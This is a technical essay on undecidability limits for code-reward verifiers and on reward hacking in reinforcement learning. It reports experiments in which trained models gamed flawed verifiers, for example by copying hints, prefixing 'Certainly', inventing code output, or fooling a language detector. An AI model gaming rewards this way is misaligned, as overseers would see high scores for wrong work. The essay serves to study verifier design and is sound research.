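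This is the closest thing in computability theory to the Qwen Team's image of verification as a receding horizon. But each patch only removes a false rejection, so a designer could stop after any patch and still have a sound verifier.

The last item is a formula for how long a correctness proof might need to be. If every provably correct program of n characters had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, and a computer could calculate f(n), then a search for a proof could stop after checking everything up to that length. If it had found no proof by then, none would exist.

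No computable formula of this kind exists, because it would solve the halting problem. The argument reuses the program t from the proof of Rice's theorem, which runs p on x and then sorts its input:

```
halts(p, x):
    write the text of t
    calculate f(length of t)
    check every possible proof up to that length
    if one of them proves that t sorts every list: return yes
    otherwise: return no
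```

If p stops on x, then t is correct, and this can be proved by listing every step of p's run and adding the proof that merge sort works. By assumption, there is then also a proof within the limit, so the procedure finds it and returns yes. If p never stops, t sorts nothing, so a sound proof system contains no proof that t sorts every list, and the procedure returns no. The procedure would therefore correctly decide whether any program stops, which is impossible, so there is no such f. Maimon and Matos give the same argument for proofs that a program halts. Calude and Staiger prove the general version, that for any computable function f, infinitely many provable statements have no proof shorter than f(n), where n is the statement's length.

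One can even write down a culprit:

```
e(list):
    check every possible proof of up to 10^100 symbols
    if one of them proves that e sorts every list: return an empty list
    otherwise: return merge_sort(list)
```

If a proof of that size existed, e would return an empty list and the proof system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, no such proof exists and e sorts every list, although no computer could finish running it. The system can prove that e sorts every list, but only in more than 10^100 symbols, for example by recording the whole search and showing that it finds no proof. For comparison, Calude and Staiger give a crude estimate of 10^80 particles of ordinary matter in the universe.

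But the reasoning in the last paragraph took only a few sentences because it assumed that the proof system is sound. Maimon and Matos describe a program of the same design for which adding the assumption that the axioms are consistent turns an enormous proof into a short one. A proof may therefore be long because the axioms are weak rather than because the program is complicated.

Each program length has a longest necessary proof. There are only finitely many programs of 1,000 characters, so the shortest proofs of those that have one form a finite list, which has a longest member. Lacerda (2014), in *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver*, constructs a bound of this kind for statements in general, using a function that grows too fast for any algorithm to compute.

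This gives a code reward another source of false rejects. A designer who accepts proofs of up to, say, 1,000 symbols per character of program will reject some programs whose proofs are all longer. The limit creates no false accepts. The result also doesn't imply that long proofs are typical. Calude and Staiger also describe infinitely many theorems, each stating that some large power of 2 is even, whose proofs are barely longer than the theorems themselves.

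### How undecidable is correctness?

Undecidable questions differ in difficulty, and small changes to a specification can make correctness harder or easier to determine. The table compares three requirements. This comparison is limited to checkable specifications, meaning those for which an algorithm can tell whether any given output is right for any given input. Sorting qualifies because a computer can check that a list is in order and contains the original items. In the table, "confirm" means that a search eventually finds the answer and is never mistaken, though it may run forever in other cases.

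| The program must... | Can a search confirm every correct program? | Can a search confirm every wrong program? |
|---|---|---|
| return the right output on 12 given inputs | Yes | No |
| never return a wrong output on any input, though it may run forever | No | Yes |
| return the right output on every input | No | No |

With 12 given inputs, the search runs the program on all of them and checks the outputs. If the program is correct, every run ends and the search confirms it, but without a time limit nobody knows how long to wait.

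If the program only has to avoid wrong outputs, a search can find any mistake. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. Every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs, so any wrong output will turn up. But no search can confirm every program that is free of wrong outputs. Suppose a sorting program ignores the list it is given, runs another program p on an input x, and then returns an empty list. It avoids wrong outputs exactly when p never stops on x, so a search that confirmed such programs would also confirm that p never stops on x. If p does stop, running it will show that, so doing both side by side would solve the halting problem.

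The last requirement is the usual meaning of "sorts every list", and it combines both difficulties. The program t from earlier is wrong exactly when p never stops on x, so a search that confirmed every wrong program would confirm every case in which p never stops. The program u, which returns an empty list for long inputs if p has stopped by then, is correct exactly when p never stops, so a search that confirmed every correct program would do the same. No search can do this, so neither search exists. If we know in advance that every program halts, a search can find all the wrong ones, but it still can't confirm all the correct ones, because u always halts.

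Logicians classify such questions by the "there is" and "for every" in their statement. The requirement about 12 inputs has the form "there is a number of steps after which the program has returned all the right outputs". The requirement to avoid wrong outputs has the form "for every input and every number of steps, the program has not returned a wrong output by then". The requirement to sort every list combines the two phrases, in the form "for every list, there is a number of steps after which the program has returned it sorted". The standard names for these levels, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are Σ₁, Π₁ and Π₂. The halting problem is among the hardest Σ₁ questions, and whether a program halts on every input is among the hardest Π₂ questions. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question could not decide every Π₂ question, although it could decide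 every Σ₁ and Π₁ question.

The levels also determine which requirements could have a certificate for every correct program. If a sound verifier had an acceptable certificate for each one, a computer could confirm any correct program by trying all possible certificates. For the 12 inputs, such certificates exist. The policy can state how many steps the program needs, and the verifier can run it for that long. The other two requirements cover every input, and the table shows that no such search is possible for them, so any sound verifier will leave some correct programs without an acceptable certificate.

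### Tools that find their own claims

So far the verifier has judged programs against one fixed specification. Cousot and colleagues study the more general setting where a tool works with a set of possible claims about programs. The claims might give a range for the output, such as "the output is always between 0 and 100". A verifier takes a program and a claim, and either confirms the claim or answers "don't know". An analyser takes only a program and produces a claim about it.

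An analyser is sound if its claims are always true. It is precise if each claim is also the strongest available, so that every other true claim in the set follows from it. For a program that always returns 5, the strongest range is "between 5 and 5", but a sound analyser may return "between 0 and 100" or even "any number".

Their version of Rice's theorem covers both analysers and verifiers. If the claims are semantic, a sound and precise analyser exists only when every claim in the set is trivial, meaning true of all programs or of none. The same holds for sound verifiers that meet two mild conditions. They must confirm at least one claim about each program, and whenever they confirm a claim they must also confirm every weaker one. A precise tool of either kind would decide every claim in the set, which is impossible by the original theorem unless the claims are trivial.

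This version shows that changing a tool's vocabulary does not get around the theorem. Whether the designer chooses output ranges, equations between variables or any other semantic claims, the tool will still miss some true claims unless it can express only trivial ones. This version also extends the theorem to tools that report information about a program without being given a particular question.

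The paper then compares the two jobs. Any analyser can serve as a verifier by checking whether the requested claim follows from the analyser's answer, which the paper assumes an algorithm can determine. When there are finitely many claims, it is also easy to build an analyser from a verifier. The analyser runs the verifier on each claim and returns the strongest one it confirms, assuming that the verifier also confirms combinations of claims it has already confirmed.

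With infinitely many claims, a verifier can be more powerful than any analyser. Take the claims "stops on input 0 within n steps", one for each n, together with an empty claim that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of the step claims precisely by running the program for n steps. Rice's theorem permits this because the number of steps a program takes is not a semantic property. An analyser with the same power would have to return the exact number of steps if the program stops and the empty claim if it does not, which would solve the halting problem.

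Cousot and colleagues state the result for every infinite set of claims, but one of their own examples is an exception. It uses claims of the form "the program's size is at most n". An analyser can run the verifier on the claims for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and return the first one the verifier confirms. The search always ends, because a verifier of the kind they consider confirms at least one claim about every program. Their proof shows only that no general method turns verifiers into equally powerful analysers for all infinite sets of claims.

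A code reward has less to do if the policy submits loop invariants or step counts with its program, because the reward then only has to check them. If the policy submits only the program, the reward has to find such facts itself, and it will sometimes have to reject a correct program because it could not find them.

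## Is a reward that never pays for a wrong program unhackable?

A sound verifier never rewards a wrong program. If that is all "unhackable" means, every sound code reward is unhackable by definition. Researchers who formally study reward hacking use a stricter definition, under which a change of policy that raises the measured reward must never lower the true one. A sound code reward usually fails to meet it because the verifier rejects some correct programs, and a policy that stops writing those programs can lower the true reward while raising the measured one.

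### The strict definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards across a set of policies. Each policy has an average value under each reward. With a yes-or-no code reward, a policy's measured reward is the share of its programs that the verifier accepts, and its true reward is the share that are correct. In these terms, the definition is:

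A measured reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies A and B such that B has a higher measured reward than A but a lower true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable on that set.

The definition does not require that training ever lead from A to B. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about the path training takes, because researchers understand that path poorly.

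Their example is a cleaning robot whose true reward is one point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Suppose the measured reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the two rewards are unhackable. Raising the measured reward means cleaning at least one more of the attic and bedroom, so the true reward can't fall even if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen. If the measured reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns a higher measured reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but a true reward of one point instead of two.

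Even the milder omission is hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a measured reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its measured reward rises to 1 while its true reward falls to 1.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this:

> If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and not constant on it rank all its policies in the same order.

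A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. This is true of the set of all policies and of the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, so the theorem still applies when a designer considers only good policies.

The theorem holds because a policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. Policies with the same measured reward therefore lie on a flat slice through the space of policies, as do policies with the same true reward. If the two sets of slices are not parallel, some small change to the policy raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. If they are parallel, the two rewards rank the policies either identically or in reverse, and a reversed ranking is hackable.

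More rewards can be unhackable when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues argued that any finite set with at least two really different policies has a non-constant, unhackable reward that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Such a reward can treat some policies as tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line.

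To see why, take three policies that write the same correct program 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the same wrong program the rest of the time. A reward that scores the correct program higher ranks the policies as the true reward does. One that scores the wrong program higher reverses the order, and one that scores both programs equally is constant across the policies. These are the only options. Even with the correction, the result shows only that some suitable reward exists, not that a given code reward is one.

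### Two policies that a sound reward ranks the wrong way

Suppose policy A always writes a correct program that the verifier cannot confirm. Half the time, policy B writes a correct program that the verifier can confirm, and the other half it writes a wrong program.

| | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong and rejected | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
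| Policy B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from A to B raises the measured reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. The reward is therefore hackable in the strict sense, even though the verifier accepted no wrong programs. This happens because the verifier gives A's correct programs the same reward, 0, as B's wrong ones.

With several tasks, the example works even without random choices. For two tasks, A could write unconfirmed correct programs for both, while B writes a confirmed program for one and a wrong program for the other. The averages are the same as in the table. But with a single task and policies that always write the same program, a sound yes-or-no reward is strictly unhackable, because the measured reward can rise only from 0 to 1, and then the new program must be correct.

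Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". They worry less about complex behaviours with a low measured reward and a high true one, because training on the measured reward is unlikely to discover them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. They worry more about simple behaviours with the same mismatch, which a policy might show early in training and then lose. Correct programs that the verifier rejects can be ordinary, so a policy could easily write many of them early in training.

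A small calculation shows how training can then reduce correctness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* models a policy that chooses among three responses, each with an adjustable score that sets its probability. Training changes the scores in whatever direction raises the measured reward fastest. Suppose the policy starts by writing an unconfirmed correct program 98% of the time, a confirmed correct program 1% of the time and a wrong program 1% of the time.

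Solving the equations shows that the share of correct programs falls from 99% to about 96% by the time the verifier accepts roughly 40% of programs, then climbs towards 100%. It falls at first because the policy writes the unconfirmed program most often, so training lowers that program's score the most, and some of the lost probability goes to the wrong program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the general condition. With a sound verifier, correctness falls whenever rejected correct programs disappear faster than accepted ones replace them.

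### The strongest valid version of the undecidability argument

In a suitable setting, no useful code reward is unhackable, but this does not follow from combining Theorem 1 with Rice's theorem, because the two theorems have incompatible assumptions. The combined argument is that an unhackable reward would have to rank policies exactly as correctness does, and no algorithm can compute correctness.

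Theorem 1 assumes finitely many states and actions. A language model writes a program one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the state is the text so far, so the number of states is finite only if programs have a maximum length. But Rice's theorem requires infinitely many programs, since a table of right answers could decide the question for any finite number of them. Open sets are also a difficulty, because a computer stores a model's weights with limited precision. A given model can therefore represent only finitely many policies, and a finite set contains no open set.

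A direct argument avoids these problems. Consider all programs in a Turing-complete language, and allow policies that choose at random between any two of them. Assume that correctness is a non-trivial semantic property. Take any code reward that computes a fixed number for each program, and suppose it is strictly unhackable. Then:

1. Every correct program earns the same reward. Suppose instead that correct program c1 earns more than correct program c2. A policy that always writes c2 has a true reward of 1. A policy that writes c1 almost always and a wrong program very rarely has a higher measured reward and a lower true one.
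2. Every wrong program earns the same reward. Suppose instead that wrong program w1 earns more than wrong program w2. Start with a policy that writes w2 almost always and a correct program very rarely. Switching to w1 every time raises the measured reward and lowers the true reward to 0.
3. Correct programs earn at least as much as wrong ones. Otherwise, switching from a correct program to a wrong one would raise the measured reward.
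4. Correct and wrong programs earn the same. If correct ones earned more, we could decide whether any program is correct by comparing its reward with that of a program known to be correct, which Rice's theorem rules out.

So the reward is constant:

Across all programs and all random mixtures of two programs, the only strictly unhackable code reward is one that gives every program the same score.

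This is the strongest valid version of the argument from undecidability. It covers tests, proof checkers and rewards for partial success, and it doesn't assume a finite number of states. A policy can't learn anything from a constant reward, so no useful code reward can be strictly unhackable over all programs and policies.

However, the result implies little about a particular training run. The two policies used to show that the reward is hackable may have to write strange programs, such as the self-referential program d described earlier. If no policy under consideration writes a correct program that the verifier rejects, a sound yes-or-no reward equals the true reward for all of them, and none can hack it.

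A reward can also be hackable on a task where an algorithm could decide correctness. A test suite that rejects some correct programs for being slow gives more reward to some correct programs than to others, so step 1 alone shows that it is hackable. Rice's theorem adds only that, over all programs, no amount of engineering will remove every mismatch between reward and correctness.

### What soundness still guarantees

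For any policy and any sound yes-or-no verifier:

> true reward = measured reward + share of programs that are correct but rejected

Every program the verifier accepts is correct, so a policy's true reward equals its measured reward plus the share of its programs that are correct but rejected. That share can't be negative, so the measured reward never exceeds the true one. If the verifier accepts 90% of a policy's programs, at least 90% of them are correct. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know how many correct programs the verifier rejects.

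The same equation limits how far the true reward can fall. The earlier policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are correct and 240 come with valid proofs, so its true reward is 0.40 and its measured reward is 0.24. Any change that raises the measured reward must leave the true reward above 0.24, so any loss is less than 0.16. Once the measured reward reaches 0.40, the true reward is at least as high as at the start.

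*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which studies imperfect models of an environment, suggests a way to grade such failures. It introduces a relaxed definition that ignores a disagreement about two policies unless both sides of it exceed some threshold. For a sound code reward, the equation implies that a disagreement can exceed a threshold only if the share of correct but rejected programs differs between the two policies by more than twice that threshold. If such programs make up at most 10% of every policy's output, no change of policy can raise the measured reward by more than 0.05 while lowering the true reward by more than 0.05. For policies A and B, both sides of the disagreement are 0.5, which is the worst case for any sound verifier.

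Soundness also guarantees that policies with the highest possible measured reward write only correct programs, under two conditions. Every task must have at least one program that the verifier accepts, and some possible policy must always write such programs. The highest possible measured reward is then 1, and any policy that reaches it writes only accepted programs, which are correct because the verifier is sound. Policy B is not a counterexample, because its measured reward is only 0.5.

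The condition that every task has an acceptable program matters because, without it, an optimal policy can still write wrong programs. If the verifier accepts nothing for one task in ten, the highest measured reward is 0.9, and a policy can reach it while always writing wrong code for those tasks. Its true reward is still at least 0.9. Similarly, a near-optimal policy with a measured reward of 0.99 writes wrong programs at most 1% of the time.

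All of this assumes that the verifier accepts only programs that do what the designer wants, which requires a correct specification as well as a working checker. The figures also apply only to the tasks used to measure them.

A complete verifier, which has no false rejects, gives the opposite guarantee. Its measured reward is never below the true reward, so a high score does not establish that any program is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that, without further knowledge of what is correct, no monitor can reliably detect the false accepts from the training record, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. A designer who knows that the verifier is sound doesn't face this problem.

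### How false accepts affect training

The experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows how large the gap between accepted and correct responses can become. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward without solving the task. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

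The set-up made this outcome easy to reach, because the initial training data included copied hints as well as correct answers. In a simpler simulation, the paper varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. With half of them wrong, correctness fell throughout the run. With 30% wrong, it rose and then fell, and with 10% wrong, it rose along with the measured reward.

Correcting the problem required information from outside the verifier. When the experimenters checked whether all accepted responses were actually correct and used the results to adjust training, correctness reached 97.2%. Checking a random quarter of them gave 95.2%.

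The deliberately damaged verifiers in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* included some that tend to give too much reward and some that tend to give too little. The task was to explain why an access-control rule had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. Training for 150 steps on the exact true reward raised the average true reward on unseen rules from 0.731 to 0.871.

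One of the damaged verifiers checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra features did not reduce the reward. Training against it produced a measured reward of 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. In one explanation, the model named eight features when three determined the decision.

The paper estimates that verifiers that give too much reward did 2.3 times as much damage as those that give too little, for the same amount of error in ranking explanations. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. In that implementation, the verifier that ignored extra features did much less absolute damage, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original. The evidence that giving too much reward does more damage is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much more.

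The paper advises designers who must choose between a verifier that over-rewards and one that under-rewards to prefer the one that under-rewards. That is consistent with the case for soundness, but the evidence is indirect. The models were not writing code, and a verifier that under-rewards on average can still over-reward some bad answers. The effects of under-rewarding were also not always mild. Training on a verifier that misread each feature 30% of the time, which counts as under-rewarding, ended at 0.641, below the result for the exploited verifier.

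A verifier's false-accept rate is a poor guide to the harm those errors cause. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

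With "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to the start of a normal calculation, whereas with "python" it wrote code and then made up the output. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers.

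False accepts that a policy can't learn to produce seem to do much less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on ordinary test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow in any family and shrank in one. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2 points. They conclude from their review of 58 studies that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

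### How false rejects affect training

If errors are random, training with a sound verifier should still lead a policy to write correct programs. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a simplified model of GRPO. In the model, the share of wrong programs shrinks towards zero if the factor given earlier, 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, is positive, and grows if it is negative. A sound verifier has no false accepts, so the factor equals its coverage, and any coverage above zero is enough in this model.

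False rejects slow training, especially near the end. In the model, the share of wrong programs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false rejects, where t is training time, but only in proportion to 1/t with them. The rates differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When almost every program is correct and accepted, the standard deviation is tiny, so the division amplifies the remaining signal. Random false rejects keep the standard deviation from shrinking.

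In experiments on Python problems, Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch between learning and unlearning, and also compared the two kinds of error at equal strength. Gupta and Joshi report that, with the factor fixed at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites contrary evidence from Mitsuhashi and co-authors, who found that random false rejects did more damage than random false accepts in school-level mathematics.

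Real verifiers reject particular kinds of correct program rather than a random selection, and a policy can sometimes adapt to avoid these rejections. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. The two models still learned to do the sums, but later. One switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both habits avoided the false rejections, but no designer would have asked for them.

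If the verifier accepts nothing on a task, the policy gets no learning signal from that task and can't adapt. Egashira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rejects everything in one subject area can at best leave performance there unchanged. A sound verifier with good average coverage could still accept nothing on its hardest tasks, where correct programs may be the most difficult to confirm.

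A reward that rejects only some correct answers can also weaken training. *TinyV* (2025) examined rule-based answer checkers in mathematics, which may reject a correct answer because of its notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of some 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Training that used a small language model to recover such answers reached an average score of 54.5, compared with 51.8 without it. The small model may also accept wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that the paper does not report how many.

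*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added coding problems with unreliable tests to the training data, including some tests that rejected the official solution. Performance on separate problems plateaued at a lower level than it did without them. The paper suggests that the policy abandons correct algorithms when faulty tests reject them, and then lacks those algorithms when a new problem needs them.

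## Does the theorem apply to typical, short or time-limited programs?

Rice's theorem concerns every program in a Turing-complete language, including self-referential ones such as d that nobody would submit. Most programs that a code reward scores are ordinary and fairly short, and they run under a time limit. A verifier can do much better on these programs than the theorem might suggest, and in some cases it can be perfect.

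### A finite table of answers

For any fixed probability distribution over programs, such as the output of a policy at one moment in training, and any error rate above zero, some verifier judges correctness with at most that error rate. Suppose the allowed error rate is 1%. Adding up the programs' probabilities, shortest program first, gives a total that approaches 100%, so it passes 99% after finitely many programs. A verifier can store the right verdict on each of those programs in a table and reject everything else.

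Rice's theorem therefore does not cap average accuracy at 99%, or even at 99.9999%. The table verifier is also sound, because its only mistakes are rejecting correct programs that are missing from the table.

But the argument shows only that the table exists, not how to find it. Valmari's *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) uses the same argument for halting and adds that we do not necessarily know which table is right. No algorithm can produce such a verifier for whatever error rate we choose. Suppose one could, for a distribution that gives every program a positive probability that a computer can calculate. To decide whether a program p is correct, we would calculate p's probability, request a verifier with an error rate below that, and run it on p. The verifier would have to be right about p, because a mistake on p alone would exceed the permitted error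 rate. We could then decide correctness for every program, which is impossible.

For the halting problem, a single number can replace the table. Consider all programs of up to 1,000 characters that take no input, and suppose we know how many of them eventually stop. We can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and then we know the rest never will. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the table would have about 10^2000 entries, while the number has only about 2,000 digits. But no algorithm can compute this number for every program length.

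Valmari proves that the information cannot shrink much further. If a tester correctly decides whether each program of up to n characters halts, it has at least n − e characters, where e is a constant that depends on the programming language. To see why, consider a program made of the tester plus a little code that uses it to find all the halting programs of up to n characters, runs each of them to the end, and then stops. This program takes longer than any program it runs, so it cannot be one of them. It therefore has more than n characters, and nearly all of them belong to the tester.

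### Algorithms that judge random programs

Since nobody can look up the right table, it matters how well a known algorithm does on programs picked at random. Researchers have studied this question mainly for the halting problem, and the answer depends on how the language represents programs.

The most optimistic result is in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013), first published in a journal in 2006. Hamkins and Miasnikov studied Turing machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on a tape, one cell at a time. A machine has n states. For each combination of state and symbol, its program gives a symbol to write, a direction to move, and either a next state or an instruction to halt. In their version, the tape has a left end, and a machine that moves left from the first cell falls off and stops working.

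Their algorithm runs a program until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in, and gives up in the last case. The share of n-state programs that it settles approaches 100% as n grows. When there are many states, a random program usually enters a new state at each of its early steps. Of the programs that reach a new state, half move left next and half move right, so the machine moves like a random walk. A random walk on a tape with an end eventually falls off with probability 1. Almost every program with many states therefore falls off before it repeats a state.

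The same trick works for some properties that Rice's theorem covers. One of Hamkins and Miasnikov's examples is whether a program's function has a value on only finitely many inputs. This is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm decides it for all programs. But a fast algorithm decides it for almost all programs of this machine.

Hamkins and Miasnikov note that their proof fails if the tape extends forever in both directions, and they call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. For any of the usual tapes, they could show only that an algorithm decides halting for at least 13.5% of programs. Roughly that share of programs have no halt instruction and so never halt.

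Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, show that the answer for typical programs can depend on how programs are numbered. In one of their numbering schemes, the original programs appear only at the perfect squares, and every other number stands for a program that stops at once. Squares become rarer among large numbers, so an algorithm can correctly say that almost every program stops just by checking that its number is not a square.

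Another scheme can express exactly the same computations, but half of all numbers stand for program 1, a quarter for program 2, an eighth for program 3, and so on. Suppose an algorithm could settle whether the program halts for almost all numbers, and reported when it could not. It would settle at least one copy of every program, because the copies of each program make up a fixed share of all numbers. We could then find out whether any program halts by running the algorithm on its copies until it settled one. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

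Valmari reports that Nancy Lynch found similar behaviour in 1974. Depending on the numbering, the share of cases a tester cannot settle may approach 0, approach 1 or keep oscillating between the two.

One way to exclude such artificial schemes is to require an efficient language. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, consider languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of symbols longer than in any other language. In these languages, every algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as the maximum program length grows. This level can differ between algorithms.

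This is compatible with the finite table. A table can handle all programs up to some length, but Bienvenu and colleagues fix the algorithm first and then let program length grow beyond what its table covers.

Valmari obtains a similar result for C++ programs paired with input files. He leaves out programs with comments, because otherwise nearly all long programs would contain them and comments do not affect what a program does. The proof uses a program P that contains the tester. P reads its input as a number x, which serves as a guess at how many halting cases of a certain size the tester fails to settle. It then works as follows:

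1. P applies the tester to every case of that size, including the case "P with input x", and counts those that the tester reports as halting.
2. P runs all the cases of that size side by side until the number that have halted equals this count plus x. Then P stops.
3. If x were the right guess, P would stop once every halting case had stopped. But P with input x would then be a halting case too, so P would have to wait for a simulation of its own whole run to finish, which is impossible.
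4. So no x that fits in the input is the right guess, and the number of halting cases that the tester misses must be larger than all of them.

This guarantees only a minute share of missed cases. If P is L bytes long, the share is 1 in 256^(L+1), which is about 1 in 10^2411 for a P of 1,000 bytes. A tester's real failure rate may be much higher, but proving that hard cases never vanish does not show that anyone will encounter one.

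*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that a program that has run for long enough will probably never stop. The probabilities depend on an assumed distribution over running times, and any such distribution makes very long times rare. The wait is also impractical, because it grows exponentially with the length of the program. The paper mentions a 3,484-bit program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By the paper's formula, one would have to run this program for more than 10^2000 steps before concluding that it will probably never stop.

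None of these random programs resembles a policy's output, which at least looks like an attempt at the task. So the results cannot show that a code reward will be accurate or that it must fail. A designer has to measure accuracy on the policy's own programs, and the measurement can go out of date.

### Rare false accepts under selection

Suppose a verifier misjudges one in a million of the programs that a policy writes. If training makes no program more than 10 times as likely as before, the error rate can rise to at most 10 in a million. But training can also make the policy write a program half the time that it used to write once in a million. If the verifier wrongly accepts that program, the error rate becomes at least 50%, although the verifier has not changed. A table verifier avoids this problem, because a shift in the policy can increase its false rejects but can't cause false accepts.

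Rare false accepts can dominate even without any training. Take a verifier that accepts every correct program and 0.1% of wrong ones, and apply it to 100,000 samples:

| Share of samples that are correct | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The verifier classifies about 99.9% of the samples correctly in both cases. But on the harder task, someone who kept sampling until the verifier accepted a program would get a wrong one about ten times out of eleven.

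Searching among more candidates can make matters worse if the verifier scores them and the search keeps the highest-scoring one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured this effect with tiny programs. Each of 60 tasks had a hidden program of four instructions, drawn from six possibilities such as "add 1", "multiply by 2" and "square". A candidate's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's. A simple judge, trained on 1,000 scored programs per task, predicted this reward from the candidate's length and from how often each instruction and each pair of neighbouring instructions occurred in it.

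The experimenters then compared the judge's favourite with the candidate that did best when they ran all of them. The table shows the average true reward of the judge's choice as a share of the average for the best candidate:

| Number of candidates | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best achievable reward | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Reddy M and Karmakar call this ratio "soundness", but it differs from the soundness of a verifier with no false accepts. With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so the ratio is 1. With 2,048 candidates, choosing by running the programs gave an average true reward of 0.831, while the judge's choices gave 0.104. That was less than the judge's choices gave with 512 candidates, even though the judge's own scores kept rising. Undecidability did not contribute to this result, because running a program on eight inputs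 was enough to find its true reward.

The decline was milder in a larger test with ten instructions and about 10 billion possible programs. With 4,096 candidates, the ratio had fallen from 0.94 to 0.32 for a weak judge and from 0.94 to 0.59 for a stronger one. But the weak judge's choices levelled off without becoming significantly worse, and the stronger judge's kept improving. The ratios fell because the choices made by running the programs improved faster.

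Suppose the judge's errors are pure noise, and that true rewards and the judge's scores both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ between them. On a standardised scale, a candidate's true reward is then ρ times its score plus noise that is independent of the score. Picking the highest score does not favour candidates with high or low noise, so the search gains ρ times as much as a search with a perfect judge. The weak judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true reward, but with 4,096 candidates it achieved only 0.32 of the perfect judge's result. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the shortfall to patterns in the judge's errors beyond random noise.

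They also tried language models as judges of ordinary Python programs, without letting the judges run the code. For the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio fell from 0.835 with two candidates to 0.729 with 32. For a stronger model it fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which was not statistically significant. On 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, the 32 samples included a program that the judge scored at 0.8 or more but that passed at most 20% of the tests. Nobody had asked the model to deceive the judge, so searching among honest attempts was enough to find a serious scoring error.

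These experiments are small. They used toy languages with 60 to 120 tasks, or 60 Python problems with at most 32 candidates, whereas reinforcement learning may sample millions of programs. They support the claim that selection can find a judge's errors, but they don't show how quickly this would happen with a strong verifier.

### Short programs and the Busy Beaver

A complete table of correct answers exists for programs up to any fixed length, so the only difficulty is finding it. Work on the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows that this is hard even for short programs.

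The Busy Beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. If we know S(n), we can tell whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

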